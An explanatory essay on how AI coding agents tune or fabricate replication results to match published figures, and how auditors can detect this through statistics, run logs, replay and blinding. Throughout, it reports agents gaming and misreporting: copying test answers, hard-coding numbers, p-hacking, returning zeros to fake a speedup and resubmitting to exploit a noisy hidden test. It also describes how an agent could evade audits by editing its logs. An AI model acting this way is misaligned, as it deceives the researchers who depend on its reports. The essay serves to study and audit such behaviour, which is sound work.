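| GPT-5 | 10.9% | 9.4% | 0% |

The checks looked for results written directly into the code, missing model files, copied logs and other signs that no real training took place. They therefore mostly measured fabrication, which is closer to echoing than to result-matching. Moukpe and colleagues did not estimate the checks' false-positive or false-negative rates.

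The search scaffold works by keeping the most promising of many attempts, so its zeros don't mean that it avoided selection. A better chance of succeeding honestly could explain why GPT-5 cheated less with the scaffold, since its success rate in the six-hour runs rose from 9.4% to 33.9%. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded slightly less often with the scaffold in the 12-hour runs. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of the scaffold made the difference. They also cannot say whether longer runs encouraged gaming, because only Claude's gaming rate rose and the 12-hour setting also allowed fewer attempts.

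Another experiment gives better evidence about pressure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise work by a different Chen and colleagues (2026), in which a user repeatedly pressed an agent to raise its score on a public test file that included the correct answers. The user could see only that score. In 403 runs across 34 machine learning tasks and 13 agents, the agent exploited the file to raise its score without improving performance on a hidden test, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more often, and greater pressure made agents start sooner. Explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped it.

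### Agents that gave up their best claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the opposite behaviour in two case studies. In each, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a tabular model's input data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

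Kirgis and colleagues then read the model's raw output and the code. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents began with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In the personas study, the agent compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

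The main agent delegated parts of the work to subagents, which misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five errors before the final draft. When the researchers repeated the second study with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

This evidence comes from only three long runs, however, and the definition of reward hacking was narrow. One of the original researchers wrote that the personas results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Forking paths can remain even when an agent discloses all its experiments. Some collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

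The agents may also have had an incentive to make modest claims. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which often criticised the soundness of the claims, and the agents responded by narrowing the claims and adding caveats. A scorer that rewarded agreement with a published number would instead have given them an incentive to match that number.

In the second study, a test on another model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. That was good practice, but one incident cannot show whether the agent would have been as careful with a result it expected.

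### From a high score to an agreeing one

An explicit request has the best evidence of the conditions that might encourage selection, because Alizadeh and colleagues changed only the prompt and kept the data and task the same. But the request strongly affected only one of their two agents. Pressure to raise a visible score also increases shortcuts. A specific prohibition can prevent many of them, but the general rule against tuning seems to have had little effect once Claude Code was asked to select.

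The evidence on iteration is less direct because it comes from comparing studies that differed in several ways, and from agents whose job was to make repeated attempts. The effect of a visible target is the least certain, though it matters most for replication. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, access to the paper led agents to copy numbers they could not have measured, but in Alizadeh and colleagues' test, showing agents the published table improved some kinds of agreement and not others.

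None of the rates in these studies predicts how often agents will tune a safety replication. The 2.4% is the rate of confirmed rule-breaking (mostly resubmissions) per attempt, and the 47.9% is the share of runs by an older model that showed signs of faked work. The agents' honesty in the open-ended studies doesn't carry over directly either, because those agents were free to report a negative result and had no published number that a reader would take as the correct answer.

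Running a new test, the remedy that worked for safety benchmarks, also doesn't transfer easily to replications. A new test will usually expose a score or match that an agent reached by luck. But if the agent reached the published 30% by lowering the judge's threshold, a new sample scored at the same threshold will probably give about 30% again.

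## What the reported numbers alone can reveal

An agent's finished reports don't show the configurations it discarded, but selection affects which numbers are reported, and that effect can become visible across many studies. Statisticians use this idea to test for p-hacking by looking for too many significant results. A test for tuned replications has to look instead for too much agreement with the published values.

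### Tests for p-hacking

When there is no real effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so values near 0.04 should be as common as values near 0.01. A real effect makes the smaller values more common. *P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) plots the significant p-values from a set of studies as a "p-curve". If values near 0.01 clearly outnumber values near 0.04, selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain the findings. The method assumes that the p-values are independent and that each would be valid if the researcher had planned only that analysis.

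The opposite pattern, with more values near 0.04, suggests p-hacking, but only some kinds of p-hacking produce it. One kind is testing the data after every few participants and stopping at the first significant result. *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, simulated this approach, and 75% of the studies reached the limit of 200 participants without a significant result. A researcher could instead use the same 200 people for 20 studies of ten and publish only the significant ones, which would leave no excess near 0.04. BITSS's *P-Curve*, a teaching page, adds that the method usually misses mild p-hacking when there is also a real effect.

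A second group of tests looks for bunching at the cut-off. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) prove in *Detecting p-hacking* that, under fairly general conditions, the p-curve never rises as p-values get larger if there is no p-hacking. A hump just below 0.05 breaks this rule. A simpler test compares the number of results just below 0.05 with the number just above it. Abel Brodeur and colleagues have looked for such bunching in economics journals. However, journals that reject non-significant papers can cause a jump at 0.05 even if no researcher p-hacked.

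The third test, which Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) introduced in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, compares the number of significant results with the number expected from each study's estimated power. Power is the chance that a study would detect the effect if the effect were real. Ten studies with 50% power should produce about five significant results, and nine or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses, but called the test exploratory. Replication Index notes that the test can falsely suggest bias if power is underestimated, and that it works best when all the studies measure a similar effect.

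### Why tuned replications pass these tests

An agent that tunes a replication aims for the published result, which can have any p-value. If it matches the estimates and standard errors of 20 papers, its replications will have a p-curve of the same shape as the originals. If the originals have mostly small p-values, so will the replications, and they will look like good evidence under the p-curve method. Replications tuned to papers that found no effect will also pass, because none of these tests flags a non-significant result. Many safety experiments report a rate, such as the share of answers that conceal a hint, without testing a hypothesis, so there may be no p-value to collect.

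### Agreement that is too close

Two honest studies of the same thing should differ somewhat, because each one draws its own random sample. The size of that difference is predictable. If the original study found a value *o* with standard error *s₁*, and an independent replication found *r* with standard error *s₂*, the standardised difference is

z = (r − o) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

If both studies measure the same true value, z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the squares of 20 z values should add up to about 20. A much larger sum means the replications differ from the originals more than chance would explain, and a much smaller one means they agree more closely than expected by chance.

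In the invented hint experiment, the original rate of 30% came from 200 answers, which gives it a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A replication of the same size has about the same standard error, so the two rates should typically differ by about 4.6 points. If the replication gives 32%, z is 0.44 and its square is 0.19. One result this close isn't suspicious, but it would be remarkable if 20 replications all came this close.

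Suppose an agent replicates 20 papers, and the squared standardized differences between its results and the published ones add up to 6. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, and the probability of a sum of 6 or less is about 0.001. Either this was a rare coincidence, or something other than chance brought the agent's results closer to the published ones.

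### Fisher and Mendel's peas

The best-known use of this reasoning is Fisher's analysis of Mendel's pea experiments. Mendel's theory predicted, for example, that three quarters of the seeds in one experiment would be round. Mendel reported 5,474 round seeds out of 7,324, 19 fewer than predicted and about half a standard error away. One result this close is unremarkable, but Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, added up the squared deviations from all the experiments and got 41.6, while chance alone would give about 84. He put the probability of such a close fit at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, recalculated it as 3 in 100,000, and Piegorsch's *The Questions Of Fit In The Gregor Mendel Controversy* gives the same figure.

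Fisher's second argument is arguably stronger. To find out whether a plant with a dominant trait also carried the hidden recessive one, Mendel grew ten of its offspring. If all ten showed the dominant trait, he classed the parent as pure. He expected a third of the plants to be pure, or 200 of the 600 he tested this way. But a carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten dominant offspring by luck, so his method should have classed about 222 as pure. He reported 201. A later experiment showed the same pattern, and Fisher calculated that such a fortunate deviation across both would occur once in 444 trials. Mendel's counts were closer to what he expected than to what his method should have produced. A replication would raise the same suspicion if it matched a published figure that the original researchers later corrected.

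Fisher thought Mendel might have had an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". At least 50 papers on the dispute over Mendel's data appeared between 1964 and 2007. In 2008, five scholars who had written about the dispute published a book meant to settle it. They rejected Fisher's other criticisms but conceded that the data still seemed to fit Mendel's theory too well.

Pires and Branco offer an explanation that needs no invented data. If Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit was in the worst fifth expected by chance, and reported the better of the two results, the expected total would fall from 84 to about 43, close to what he reported. Their evidence that he did this is circumstantial. Mendel wrote that he repeated one poorly fitting experiment, but he gave both results. He also mentioned several other experiments without giving their numbers. Earlier analysts had concluded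 that someone adjusted the results rather than leaving some out, but Pires and Branco found that their model also reproduced the pattern of individual deviations.

Mendel's theory was right, so this kind of selection would only have made correct results look tidier. Pires and Branco show that it can also make a wrong theory look correct. With 100 observations, a theory that predicts 50% can easily appear to fit when the true rate is 45%. Making a wrong theory appear to fit becomes harder as the sample grows or the theory gets further from the truth.

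### How much tuning the test can detect

The table applies the test to 20 replications, each the size of the hint experiment. "Tuned" means the agent searched until its result was within 3 points of the published one, with results spread evenly over that range.

| What the agent did | Average sum of squares | Chance of a sum this low without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reported every first result | 20 | 54% |
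| Tuned 10 of the 20 | 11.4 | 7% |
| Reran the worst-fitting fifth once and kept the better result | 10.3 | 4% |
| Tuned all 20 | 2.9 | 3 in a million |

An agent that tunes all its replications is easy to catch, but one that tunes half of them will often go undetected. We would expect a sum of 6 if the agent had tuned about 16 of the 20 replications.

### Matches and near misses

A simpler counterpart to the excess-significance test is to count the matches. With a tolerance of 3 points, an honest replication of the hint experiment matches only about half the time even if the published finding is sound, because the original rate is an estimate from 200 answers. In a set of 20 such replications, about ten should match, and 18 or more would match in only about one in 5,000 such sets. A benchmark on which agents match nearly every target may therefore be measuring something other than careful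 replication, unless its tolerances are wide compared with the sampling error.

The counterpart of the bunching test compares results just inside the tolerance with results just outside it. In honest replications of the hint experiment, about 15% of results should be between 2 and 3 points from the target, and about 13% between 3 and 4 points. If 30 results fall into these two bands, about 16 should be inside the tolerance. If all the replications were honest, the probability of finding 24 or more there would be less than 1 in 300. Getting 30 results in the two bands takes about 100 honest replications, so this test needs far more data than the sum-of-squares test.

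Comparing the number of results just inside and just outside the tolerance can detect tuning that the sum of squares misses. Suppose both studies have 800 answers, so the difference between their results has a standard error of only 2.3 points. An agent that adjusts its threshold until its result is within 3 points of the published one may leave many results just inside that tolerance and few just outside. Because those many results are more than one standard error from the target, the sum of squares would look normal or even high. An agent that aims for the exact published number would instead leave both bands nearly empty and produce a very low sum.

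### Innocent agreement and hidden tuning

None of these tests works on a single replication. An honest replication of the hint experiment comes within half a point of the original about 13% of the time, so even a nearly perfect match does not prove tuning by itself.

Close agreement is also innocent when the two studies are not independent. If an agent reruns the original code on the original data, it should get the same number, and the formula for z does not apply. Reusing the questions, as most safety replications do, has a similar but weaker effect. In the earlier example, the model's answers vary on only 50 of the 200 questions, but the usual formula for the standard error treats all 200 answers as uncertain. The sum for twenty honest replications would then average about 8, and it would be 6 or less about a quarter of the time. An auditor who expected 20 would accuse an honest agent.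 To avoid this, the auditor can ask the model each question several times and calculate the standard error from how much its answers to the same question vary.

Two other problems make tuning harder to see because they increase the sum of squares. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results, so published rates tend to be further from zero than the true ones, and honest replications tend to come out lower. A newer model or a replacement judge can also change the true value. A few large honest differences can offset many small, tuned ones. If all the replications fall short of the originals by a similar number of standard errors, the auditor can subtract the average z from each before squaring, and expect a sum of about 19 instead of 20. If the shifts vary from paper to paper, there is no simple correction.

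Selection can also happen after the agent has finished. A user who runs 40 honest replications and publishes the 20 that match will produce the same low sum as an agent that tunes. Replication Index's *P-Curve Does Not Detect P-Hacking* (2025) makes the similar point that an excess of significant results can come from p-hacking or from leaving out the failures, and a test that detects the excess may not distinguish the two.

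Finally, an agent that knows about the test could aim for a realistic spread. Fisher noted that people who invent data usually make them fit too well, because they underestimate how often chance produces large deviations. A coding agent can avoid this by drawing its deviations from the right distribution. But about half of its results in the hint experiment would then fall outside the tolerance. An agent that gains only from matches therefore cannot have both a high score and a normal sum, as long as the tolerance is narrow compared with the sampling error.

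### How agents' p-values bunch below 0.05

The best evidence that agents leave such traces comes from economics, though it concerns statistical significance rather than agreement with a published number. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data from an employment programme with no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result 54% (Claude Opus 5.5), 74% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), 88% (GPT-6.1-Sol) and 98% (GPT-6-Luna) of the time, whereas about 5% would be expected from an agent that had chosen its analysis in advance.

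Gunsilius and colleagues used data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling result it could justify, first on the full data and then on 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants. The reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. To find the cause, they ran the agent's full-data analysis on each subset, then added the agent's other choices for that subset step by step. Most of the bunching came from changes to the specification, including which measure of employment to use. The agent was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure when that measure gave the most significant result, and more than 12 times as likely for one option.

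A reviewer would not have noticed anything wrong with the individual analyses. Two other models checked them and judged 99.5% to be methodologically sound.

### Correcting a result by replaying the agent

An agent is a program, so researchers can do something with it that they cannot do with a human analyst: reset it and give it the same task with different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. Their method has four steps:

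1. Run the agent once on the full data and keep its final analysis and p-value.
2. Run that analysis on many random subsets of the data, and separate the subsets where it gives a p-value at least as small as the original from those where it gives a larger one.
3. Start the agent afresh on subsets from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Raise the p-value if the agent chooses that analysis more often when the result looks good.

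If *p* is the original p-value, and the agent chooses the analysis again in a share *a* of the favourable subsets and *b* of the others, the corrected value is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When *a* and *b* are equal, the corrected p-value equals *p*. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, so its p-value did not change. It usually declined to lead with the most significant result, but it often reported false findings in the simulated data.

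In the simulations with GPT-6-Luna, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. When the programme did raise employment, however, the corrected test detected the smaller of two effects only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method needs hundreds or thousands of runs, and it fails if the agent never chooses the same analysis again. It also assumes that the agent selects analyses on small subsets much as it does on the full data, and that it describes its analysis accurately.

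On the simulated data, three of the four agents also adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the main finding, and at most a quarter of the reports on significant findings gave it in the opening.

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment, in which agents' results differed according to their stated beliefs about immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again produced results that fit its assigned belief. No agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in the direction of its belief, even though GPT-6-Luna selected strongly when the prompt asked for a compelling finding. Evidence about what makes agents select can therefore become outdated within a model generation, which is a reason to test the particular agent that did the work.

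An auditor could adapt the replay method to a single replication. Suppose the agent in the hint experiment chose a judge threshold of 4 and matched the published 30%. The auditor would apply that threshold to random subsets of the answers, separate the subsets that match from those that don't, and start the agent afresh on both. If the agent's reason for choosing 4 was unrelated to the target, it should choose 4 about equally often in the two groups. If it chose 4 in 60% of the matching subsets and 15% of the others, closeness to the target was probably influencing its choice. Gunsilius and colleagues tested the replay method only on p-values, so how well it would work for matches is unknown.

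## Tracing each reported number through the record of the run

Someone who commissions a single replication can't run a statistical test on 20 of them, but may be able to read the record of what the agent did. In the invented hint experiment, the agent reports a concealment rate of 31% at a judge threshold of 4. If it had already measured 24% at a threshold of 5, an auditor with a full record could find that result.

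### The audit step by step

An audit for result-matching has five steps:

1. Save every command, its output and its full configuration with a program that the agent cannot alter, and keep the failed runs.
2. Link each number in the report to the execution that produced it.
3. List every execution of the final measurement, which here means every time the agent calculated a concealment rate.
4. Compare that list with the report.
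5. Mark every setting that the agent changed after it first compared a result with the target.

Suppose the record of the hint experiment contains four executions:

| Execution | What the agent ran | Concealment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New answers, judge A, threshold 5 | None (crashed after 140 answers, before judging) |
| 2 | 200 new answers, judge A, threshold 5 | 24% |
| 3 | The same 200 answers, judge B, threshold 5 | 22% |
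| 4 | The same 200 answers, judge A's stored scores, threshold 4 | 31% |

The reported 31% comes from the fourth execution, so the agent measured it rather than copying the published figure. But the agent completed the measurement three times and reported only one result, and it changed the judge and then the threshold after seeing the 24%. The record therefore shows that the agent tried other configurations and did not disclose them. The auditor has to infer from the order of events whether the published result influenced the agent's choice. The inference is strong here because the agent tried alternatives after a miss and stopped at the first match, but it may have had another reason to lower the threshold. The auditor can ask for a corrected report without settling this, since the 24% and the 22% belong in it either way.

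The recorder can most easily miss the change of threshold, because recounting stored scores takes one line of code and calls no model. It must therefore save code that the agent runs interactively as well as the programs it launches. Bills from the companies that host the models provide a partial check. The report describes 200 answers and 200 judgements, but the bills would list 340 answers and 400 judgements. This difference would show the crashed run and the second judge, but not the new threshold.

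The record should also include what the agent received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, the agent's steps and outputs. They say the inputs are hard to reconstruct because they come from the task, the scaffold and the company that made the model. An auditor needs these inputs to distinguish an agent that searched for a match to the published result on its own initiative from one whose user asked for a match. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to contain the grader's instructions and decision.

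*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, begins with defining the purpose of the analysis. For a replication, it would be better to ask how many times the agent completed the final measurement and how many of those results appear in its report than to ask an open-ended question such as "did the agent cheat?" Two auditors should be able to agree on those counts.

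### RECLAIM's audit of 400 attempts

RECLAIM, a benchmark from September 2026, uses several of these steps on 100 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues set each paper's target as the result of the experiment that supports its main claim with the fewest resources. The agent sees the target but has to work out the configuration from the paper. If the target is a single number and the paper gives no tolerance, the agent's result must fall within 5% of it. For a published rate of 30%, that would be 1.5 percentage points either way.

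These papers are not specifically about safety, and Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded any experiment that needs a paid or closed model, which would rule out many safety experiments.

Four agents attempted each paper once, for 400 attempts in total. Claude Sonnet 5 then audited the runs. It started by assuming that a run deserved a low score, treated the agent's report as unverified claims, and traced each number to the command that produced it. It could write small programs to recalculate a result from saved outputs, but it did not repeat the experiment.

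The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73 of them. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 15% for papers released without code.

The agents' self-reports erred in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, of which the auditor confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. Some of the unclaimed successes may reflect missing or unreadable self-assessments, because the agents returned a readable one in only 359 runs. Even so, an agent's own verdict is a poor guide to what it did, and correcting it by a fixed amount wouldn't help.

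### Violations and honest misses

The auditor classified each violation by type, such as a number typed directly into the code, a number copied from the paper, a test on the wrong data or an easier metric than the one in the claim. It also rated how serious each violation was. A serious violation automatically replaced the auditor's score with zero, which happened in 53 runs. An agent that ran the right experiment and honestly missed the target got a low or middling score but no violation.

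An agent that took its number from a results file shipped with the code could score up to 4 out of 10 if it disclosed this, but scored zero if it presented the number as its own measurement.

In nine runs, the main failure was echoing a shipped number. Salunkhe and colleagues use this category for runs in which the agent ran the right experiment, missed the target, found a passing number in the authors' files and reported it instead of its own result. An auditor can detect this by comparing the number the run produced with the number in the report.

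Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 score for identifying reproductions, measured against the human grades, was 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the auditor's confirmed runs that the humans also confirmed with the share of the humans' confirmed runs that the auditor also confirmed. If the humans confirmed about 73 runs, as the auditor did, about 60 runs were confirmed by both. Only one person graded each run, so we don't know how often two humans would have agreed.

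A reproduction can be confirmed even when most of the reported improvement is missing. One paper reports that a change to a language model's design lowers its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 26.73 to 25.76. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 24.93 with the change, which is within 5% of the target, and the auditor confirmed the reproduction. But the agent got 25.07 without the change, so the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. Because the 5% tolerance was wider than the reported improvement, the model without the change would also have matched the target. The agent disclosed both numbers, and the auditor noted the smaller gap.

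### Changes before and after a miss

Two of RECLAIM's annotated runs show why the order of events matters. In one, the authors' program for predicting links in a network ignored a setting that should have been 0.9 and used 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 found the mistake in the code and fixed it before its first training run. Five seeds then averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89. The agent had no result when it made the correction, so it could not have been reacting to a mismatch with the published number.

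In the other run, MiniMax-M2.7 had to reproduce the speedup from replacing parts of a language model with a calculation that needs less compute. Its faithful version missed the target. The agent then made those parts return zeros, which is faster because it skips the calculation. The auditor disqualified the run.

Changes made after a result misses a published figure can still be legitimate, especially when that figure isn't the one the agent is trying to replicate. Successful agents in RECLAIM checked the parts they rebuilt against the paper's other figures before spending computing time on them. The most common agent error, in 63 of the 400 combinations, was to rebuild the method without this check. One agent's version of a paper's baseline scored 54.2% instead of the published 61.4%. The agent saw the gap but carried on, and ended at 40.8% against a target of 65.9%.

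An auditor should record which published figure the agent compared its result with. If the agent changed a setting after a comparison with the baseline, it may have been legitimately checking its set-up, but a change made after a comparison with the headline result needs an explanation in the report.

### Would RECLAIM penalise repeated attempts?

The auditor's rubric in RECLAIM has no specific violation for an agent that runs the final measurement with 20 seeds and reports only the one that came within the tolerance. The "cherry-picked metric" violation covers reporting an easier metric, not reporting the best of several runs on the right one. A single run without a fixed seed earns 9 out of 10 if it lands within the tolerance. The auditor notes whether the metric varies from run to run and whether the agent averaged it, but under the rubric this "never moves the score". If a run contains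 several candidate values, the auditor picks the one that fits the paper's configuration and explains why, but doesn't have to count the others.

An auditor could still object to a search, because the rubric has an open category for any other break in a number's history and the agents' instructions include a warning that one lucky seed doesn't reproduce an average over several. Whether an agent loses points for a search therefore depends on how the auditor judges that run. The human graders used the same rubric, so their agreement with the auditor is no evidence that either would penalise a search.

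The instructions also encourage stopping bias. After a miss, the agent should look for differences in data, seed, precision, metric and protocol before it accepts the result. The instructions include no comparable search for errors after a match.

At least one agent may have gone further and tried several ways of scoring until one worked. A language model sorted the runs by their main failure, and one of its provisional labels was "eval-protocol-shopping". Salunkhe and colleagues merged this label into their nine final categories, none of which describes such a search. However, they have released every graded transcript, so someone could count the completed measurements behind each of the 73 confirmed reproductions without running new experiments.

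RECLAIM's program writes logs of the agent's commands and steps to a folder that the agent can edit, and no check would detect a change. Salunkhe and colleagues disclose this and tell the auditor to treat the folder as unverified. But an agent could still delete its failed attempts, and the auditor would then see only a clean log and a genuine final run. Saving a second copy where the agent can't write would easily fix most of this problem.

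### Requiring evidence before the agent may finish

Another approach is a completion gate, which stops the agent from declaring success until it has filed the evidence. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a gate built for the twelve runs in which agents matched all 158 of their targets. For each target, the agent must file the run that produced the result, the code, configuration and seed behind it, and a comparison with the paper. The system also stores a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so the agent can't edit the code afterwards without detection.

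The record keeps failed runs and runs that the agent later replaced, which an auditor needs to list the attempts. But the agent has to start the recorder, so any trial it runs without the recorder may leave no trace.

The gate also rewards matching, because it opens only when every target matches. If the agent stops early, it receives up to ten follow-up prompts to continue until they all do. An agent may document a failure to reproduce a result, but its work then never counts as complete. The agent also writes the rule for accepting each result before judging the output. This order is meant to stop it from loosening the rule after a miss, but it can still choose a loose rule at the start. A better gate for replications would open once the agent had run the planned measurement and reported every attempt, whether or not the result matched.

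### Auditors with access to the whole history

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every action. A separate audit agent can search the checkpoints, repeat an analysis or return to an earlier state. When the researchers planted false claims in the records, the audit agent identified them with an F1 of 96.5%. The share of human reviewers' reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high for reviewers with the audit agent as for those with only the paper and code.

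In this project, which was not safety research, the audit agents also caught a real problem. A research agent had gained access to the test data during model development. The researchers traced the access to a particular round, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and repeated the affected work.

The 96.5% probably overstates how well such an auditor would detect result-matching. A planted false claim contradicts the record, but the report of a tuned replication may contain only true claims, so the auditor would have to notice that something is missing from it.

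People can easily overlook a search, as happened in a 2026 automated alignment research project. A team of Claude agents tried to teach a model combinations of new concepts, and a hidden test scored each submission. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But one agent had decided that the hidden test's scores were mostly noise, and it made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to take advantage of that noise. Another had stopped using the public test and was tuning its work directly on the hidden one.

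The researchers found these cases by copying an agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what it was working on. A judge model then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour fitted what the researchers wanted. This method takes few resources and was surprisingly informative, but an agent can lie in its answers. The list of near-duplicate submissions is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself.

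### When only the code is available

Outsiders can seldom carry out a full audit. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The sample is mainly AI research systems, with a few from other sciences.

Without those records, an auditor can still compare the code with the paper. Iversen and colleagues did this with AuditOwl, the system that reported 609 discrepancies in NeurIPS papers. In a random sample of 100 papers, 87 had released code, but there were only 8 for which AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it tried to trace. Published papers, like agents' replications, can therefore contain numbers that an auditor can't trace to code.

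A code audit can reveal that a paper describes a threshold of 5 while the program uses 4. It usually can't show that the researchers tried both, because released code tends to contain only the final version. If the agent in the hint experiment published its last program and a report stating a threshold of 4, the two would agree.

### Searches that leave no trace

A record covers only the sessions that somebody saved. An agent might try several judges on Monday, and its user might start a new session on Tuesday with instructions to use the most lenient one. Tuesday's record would show only one configuration and one run, which matched the published result. A user could also start ten agents and pass on only one report. To detect either case, the auditor needs a complete list of the project's sessions, preferably from the company that provides the model, because the user may have an interest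 in leaving some out. Rerunning the final set-up with fresh seeds would expose a lucky seed, but it would not reveal that the judge was chosen for its leniency.

An agent's commands don't show every choice it makes. For example, it might read the judge's scores and run only the threshold that will give 30%. Its chain of thought may reveal this, but the auditor can't count on having it. In RECLAIM's transcripts, Muse Spark 1.2 has a one-line remark in each round instead of the reasoning shown for the other agents. Even a full chain of thought may leave out what influenced the choice.

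An agent that remembers the published result from training can also choose a configuration that reproduces it on the first try. The auditor would then find no comparison with the published number in the log and no settings changed afterwards. Asking the agent before the first run to justify each setting the paper doesn't specify would at least record its reasons, although it could invent them.

Finally, the auditor may miss the same problems as the agent. If both models classify adjusting a judge until the result looks right as routine debugging, the auditor won't flag the search even after reading all of it. RECLAIM's auditor was a Claude model and none of the four agents was, so its results don't show how well a model audits its own family. Researchers could measure this by planting undisclosed searches in the records of honest runs, much as Queen and colleagues planted false claims, and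 counting how many each auditor finds. The planted cases should include reports in which every statement is true.

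## Hiding the target, altering it and rerunning the final setup

If an agent guesses which threshold will give the published rate and runs only that one, its record looks the same as an honest agent's. But an auditor can restart the agent many times with no memory of earlier runs. Hiding the published result from some of the runs tests whether seeing it changes what the agent reports. Showing different targets in different runs tests whether the agent's result changes to match the target. Both experiments measure how the agent tends to behave, so to check a particular report, the auditor can rerun the agent's final configuration on new answers and see whether the match was luck.

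### Blind analysis in physics

For decades, physicists have used blind analysis, in which they hide the result, or part of the data, from themselves until they have finished making choices that could affect it. Klein and Roodman trace the idea to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by pawing the ground. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer answer. People around him had been unconsciously signaling when to stop.

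Frank Dunnington warned in 1932 about working towards a certain value. He could not calculate his own result without the exact angle between his electron source and his detector, so he asked his machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not learn the true angle until the end. In 1985, a group at Irvine testing Newton's law of gravity knew one of its test masses only to within 1%, while someone outside the group kept the exact figure. The group wanted to prevent a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right.

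The KTeV collaboration, which measured a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, used a hidden offset. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about the value, so there were two numbers to drift towards. KTeV's software never displayed the measured value *x*. It displayed

±*x* + *C*,

where a random number generator had picked both the sign and the constant *C* and kept them secret. The physicists could see how far a correction moved the result, but not whether it moved it closer to either earlier value. They had to drop the secret sign early to study their uncertainties, but they removed the constant only a week before they announced the result.

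Physicists already know the accepted result, so they hide their own from themselves. The same method would suit an agent that may remember the published number from training. In the invented hint experiment, a program the agent could not access would store the judge's scores and add a secret constant, say 9 points, to every concealment rate it returned. A rate of 20% would appear as 29%. The agent could still learn that fixing a bug raised the rate by 4 points, but not whether the rate had reached the published 30%. Once the agent declared its configuration final, the program would reveal the true rate.

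This fails if the agent can read the answers and count the concealing ones. Klein and Roodman likewise warn that none of their techniques works when people inspect events one by one. A hidden offset could also disguise a broken judge that returns 0% every time, so the agent should still see error messages and intermediate figures, such as how often the model took the hint. The agent may correct an obvious mistake it finds after the true rate appears. Klein and Roodman don't think blinding obliges anyone to publish a result they know is wrong, but they advise stating which changes were made after the true rate appeared.

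### Separating a paper's method from its results

The other way to blind an agent is to hide the target. The auditor gives one group of runs the paper's method without its results and another group the full paper, then compares how often each group matches the published result.

In the earlier example, where the true rate is 20%, an agent that picks one configuration without regard to the target matches the published 30% about 11% of the time, whether or not it can see the paper's results. An agent that searches 20 configurations for a match succeeds about 89% of the time, but only if it knows the published result. With 20 runs where the results are visible and 20 where they are hidden, the auditor would expect the honest agent to match about twice in each group, and the searching agent to match about 18 times when the results are visible and about twice when they are hidden.

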